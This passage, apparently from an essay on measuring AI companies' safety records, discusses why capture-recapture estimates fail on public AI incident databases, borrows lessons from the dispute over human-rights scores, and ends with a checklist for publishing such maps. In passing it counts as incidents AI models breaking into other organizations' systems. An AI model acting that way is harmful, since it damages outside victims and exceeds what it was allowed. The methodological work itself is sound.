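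Public lists of AI incidents fail this check. The obvious pair to compare is the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives their sizes as 1,460 and 9,218 incidents respectively. Both depend on the news, so one company blog post can lead to a hundred articles and an entry in each database. The overlap then measures how much coverage the post got. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

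Adding a third database probably won't help. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds that the AI Incident Database and another collection, AIAAIC, use similar processes, in which anyone can submit a report and editors review it.

Aviation researchers have faced the same problem. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, merged records from 128 sources into a collection of 279,485 aviation accidents and incidents. Capture-recapture might have shown how many events no authority had recorded, but the two global lists that could have served as a check were already in the collection. Kolomiiets therefore gives no such estimate and instead records every source that contributed to each entry. An AI incident database could do the same, so analysts could at least see which entries trace back to the same announcement.

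*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) lists the other standard assumptions, and AI incidents fit them badly too:

- *The population is fixed.* New faults keep occurring, so the lists have to cover the same dates.
- *At least one list is equally likely to catch every fault.* A break-in at another company is much easier to notice than a manager ignoring a warning, so the estimate will tend to be too low.
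- *Nothing is on a list twice, and the analyst can match entries perfectly.* Irregular and Anthropic count the same break-ins differently, so even the size of the overlap is open to argument.

Researchers use the method on deaths and violence, with far more data than the five or ten public incidents a frontier developer might have in a year. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) uses seven datasets with 49,833 records of 34,962 people. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the records include 62–81% of deaths, but cautions that some dependence between the reporting channels may remain after its statistical adjustments. Sparse data are a problem even for established users. The British figures on modern slavery in *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data*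 (2019) come from six lists, and two of the 15 possible pairs of lists have no case in common.

Mappers therefore shouldn't use capture-recapture to compare companies on public evidence. It could work inside one company, for example if an embedded assessor and the company's staff separately searched the same 10,000 test transcripts, using the same definition of a fault and without seeing each other's results. The overlap between their findings would give a rough idea of how many faults both had missed, though not of faults that left no trace in the transcripts.

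### Separating conduct from the standard of reporting

Surveillance bias can also make a record seem to get worse over time, as monitors find out more. Political scientists have argued for years about whether this has happened with human rights records. Amnesty International and the US State Department publish annual reports on abuses, and two academic projects, the Political Terror Scale and CIRI, turn the reports into scores for each country. Clark and Sikkink (2013), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, found that changes in the information available had affected both the reports and the scores.

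The State Department's report on Guatemala, for example, had 329 words on torture in 1981 and 3,669 in 2001. CIRI coded torture there as "frequent" in 1981, "some" in 1991 and "frequent" again in 2001. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, points out that the last change could reflect more torture, or just a longer report and stricter monitors.

Fariss tried to separate the two with a latent-variable model, which uses several indicators to infer something that nobody can observe directly, such as a government's respect for human rights. The technique comes from educational testing. If pupils' marks stay the same while the exam gets harder every year, the pupils must be improving. But to know that the exam is getting harder, the examiner needs some questions whose difficulty stays the same.

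In simplified form, the model looks like this:

chance of the worst score = F(strictness of monitors − respect for rights)

F turns any number into a probability. With strictness at 0 and respect at 1, a country has a 27% chance of the worst score. If strictness rises to 1 and respect stays at 1, the chance rises to 50%. If respect also rises, to 2, the chance returns to 27%, so the government's improvement doesn't show in its score.

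Fariss let strictness change from year to year for the eight indicators based on annual reports. He held it constant for five others, which record events such as genocides and political executions. He argued that these five make a stable baseline because mass killings are hard to miss and researchers update the records when new evidence appears, whereas nobody revises the old annual reports.

The correction greatly changed the conclusions. Earlier scores had shown almost no progress in 35 years. Fariss's estimates, which cover 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010, show respect for human rights improving after a low point in the 1970s. Earlier research had also found that countries that ratified the UN Convention Against Torture had worse records. With the corrected scores, ratification was associated with better records, although the evidence that the association differed from zero was fairly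 weak.

The most damaging reply came from Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* They replaced all the data on lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical improving trend, so the trend must have come from the records of mass killing. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

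Monitors may well have become stricter, as Fariss says, and the Guatemalan reports became longer. But to conclude that torture has declined, a reader has to assume that it rises and falls with mass killing, and a government can stop massacring people but keep torturing prisoners. Replacing data with random numbers is a good test for any complicated governance score. If a ranking of AI companies stays the same when someone does this to half the evidence, that half isn't contributing to the ranking.

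A latent-variable model is not yet practical for AI companies. The AI Safety Index covered seven companies in Summer 2025 and nine in Summer 2026, which gives 16 company-years, compared with Fariss's 9,267 observations. The reviewers and indicators also changed between the two editions. It is also unclear what the stable baseline would be. Confirmed break-ins at other organizations by a company's models are the closest equivalent to mass killings, because victims can report them independently. But a company whose models have never broken into anything may still let its executives overrule safety staff at will.

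The debate suggests some simpler precautions. A scorecard's publisher can repeat a few questions word for word every year. When the rules or reviewers change, the current reviewers can rescore a sample of last year's evidence under the current rules. If a company scored 60% last year and the same evidence now earns 50%, the change in scoring accounts for ten percentage points of any drop this year.

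It also helps to distinguish between kinds of change, as *What bias?* does for human rights scores. A company's count of faults can rise because the company searches harder, discloses more or defines more things as faults, so a map should give the date of each such change.

### A checklist for publishing or judging a map

- *Are the unknowns visible?* Every score should come with its bounds and the number of unknowns behind them. If the author has narrowed the bounds, the assumptions should be next to the result, along with the point at which the conclusion would change.
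- *Does each entry have a date and a route?* Readers should be able to tell whether a fact came from the company, a regulator, a court, a journalist, an outside assessor or a victim, and when it was true. Ten articles based on one blog post count as one source.
- *Does the ranking stop where the bounds overlap?* A third company with eight links present and two unknown would have bounds of 80–100%. It ranks above A, whose maximum is 70%. B, at 20–90%, overlaps with both, so the map should leave it unranked.
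- *Has anyone gone back to the old unknowns?* Court records, outside assessments and late disclosures can fill in cells from earlier years. The author should correct the old entry, keep the previous version, and count how many unknowns turned out to be present and how many absent. If 15 of 20 turned out to be present, counting unknowns as absent was probably too harsh on that company, unless the 20 came to light in a way that favoured good news.
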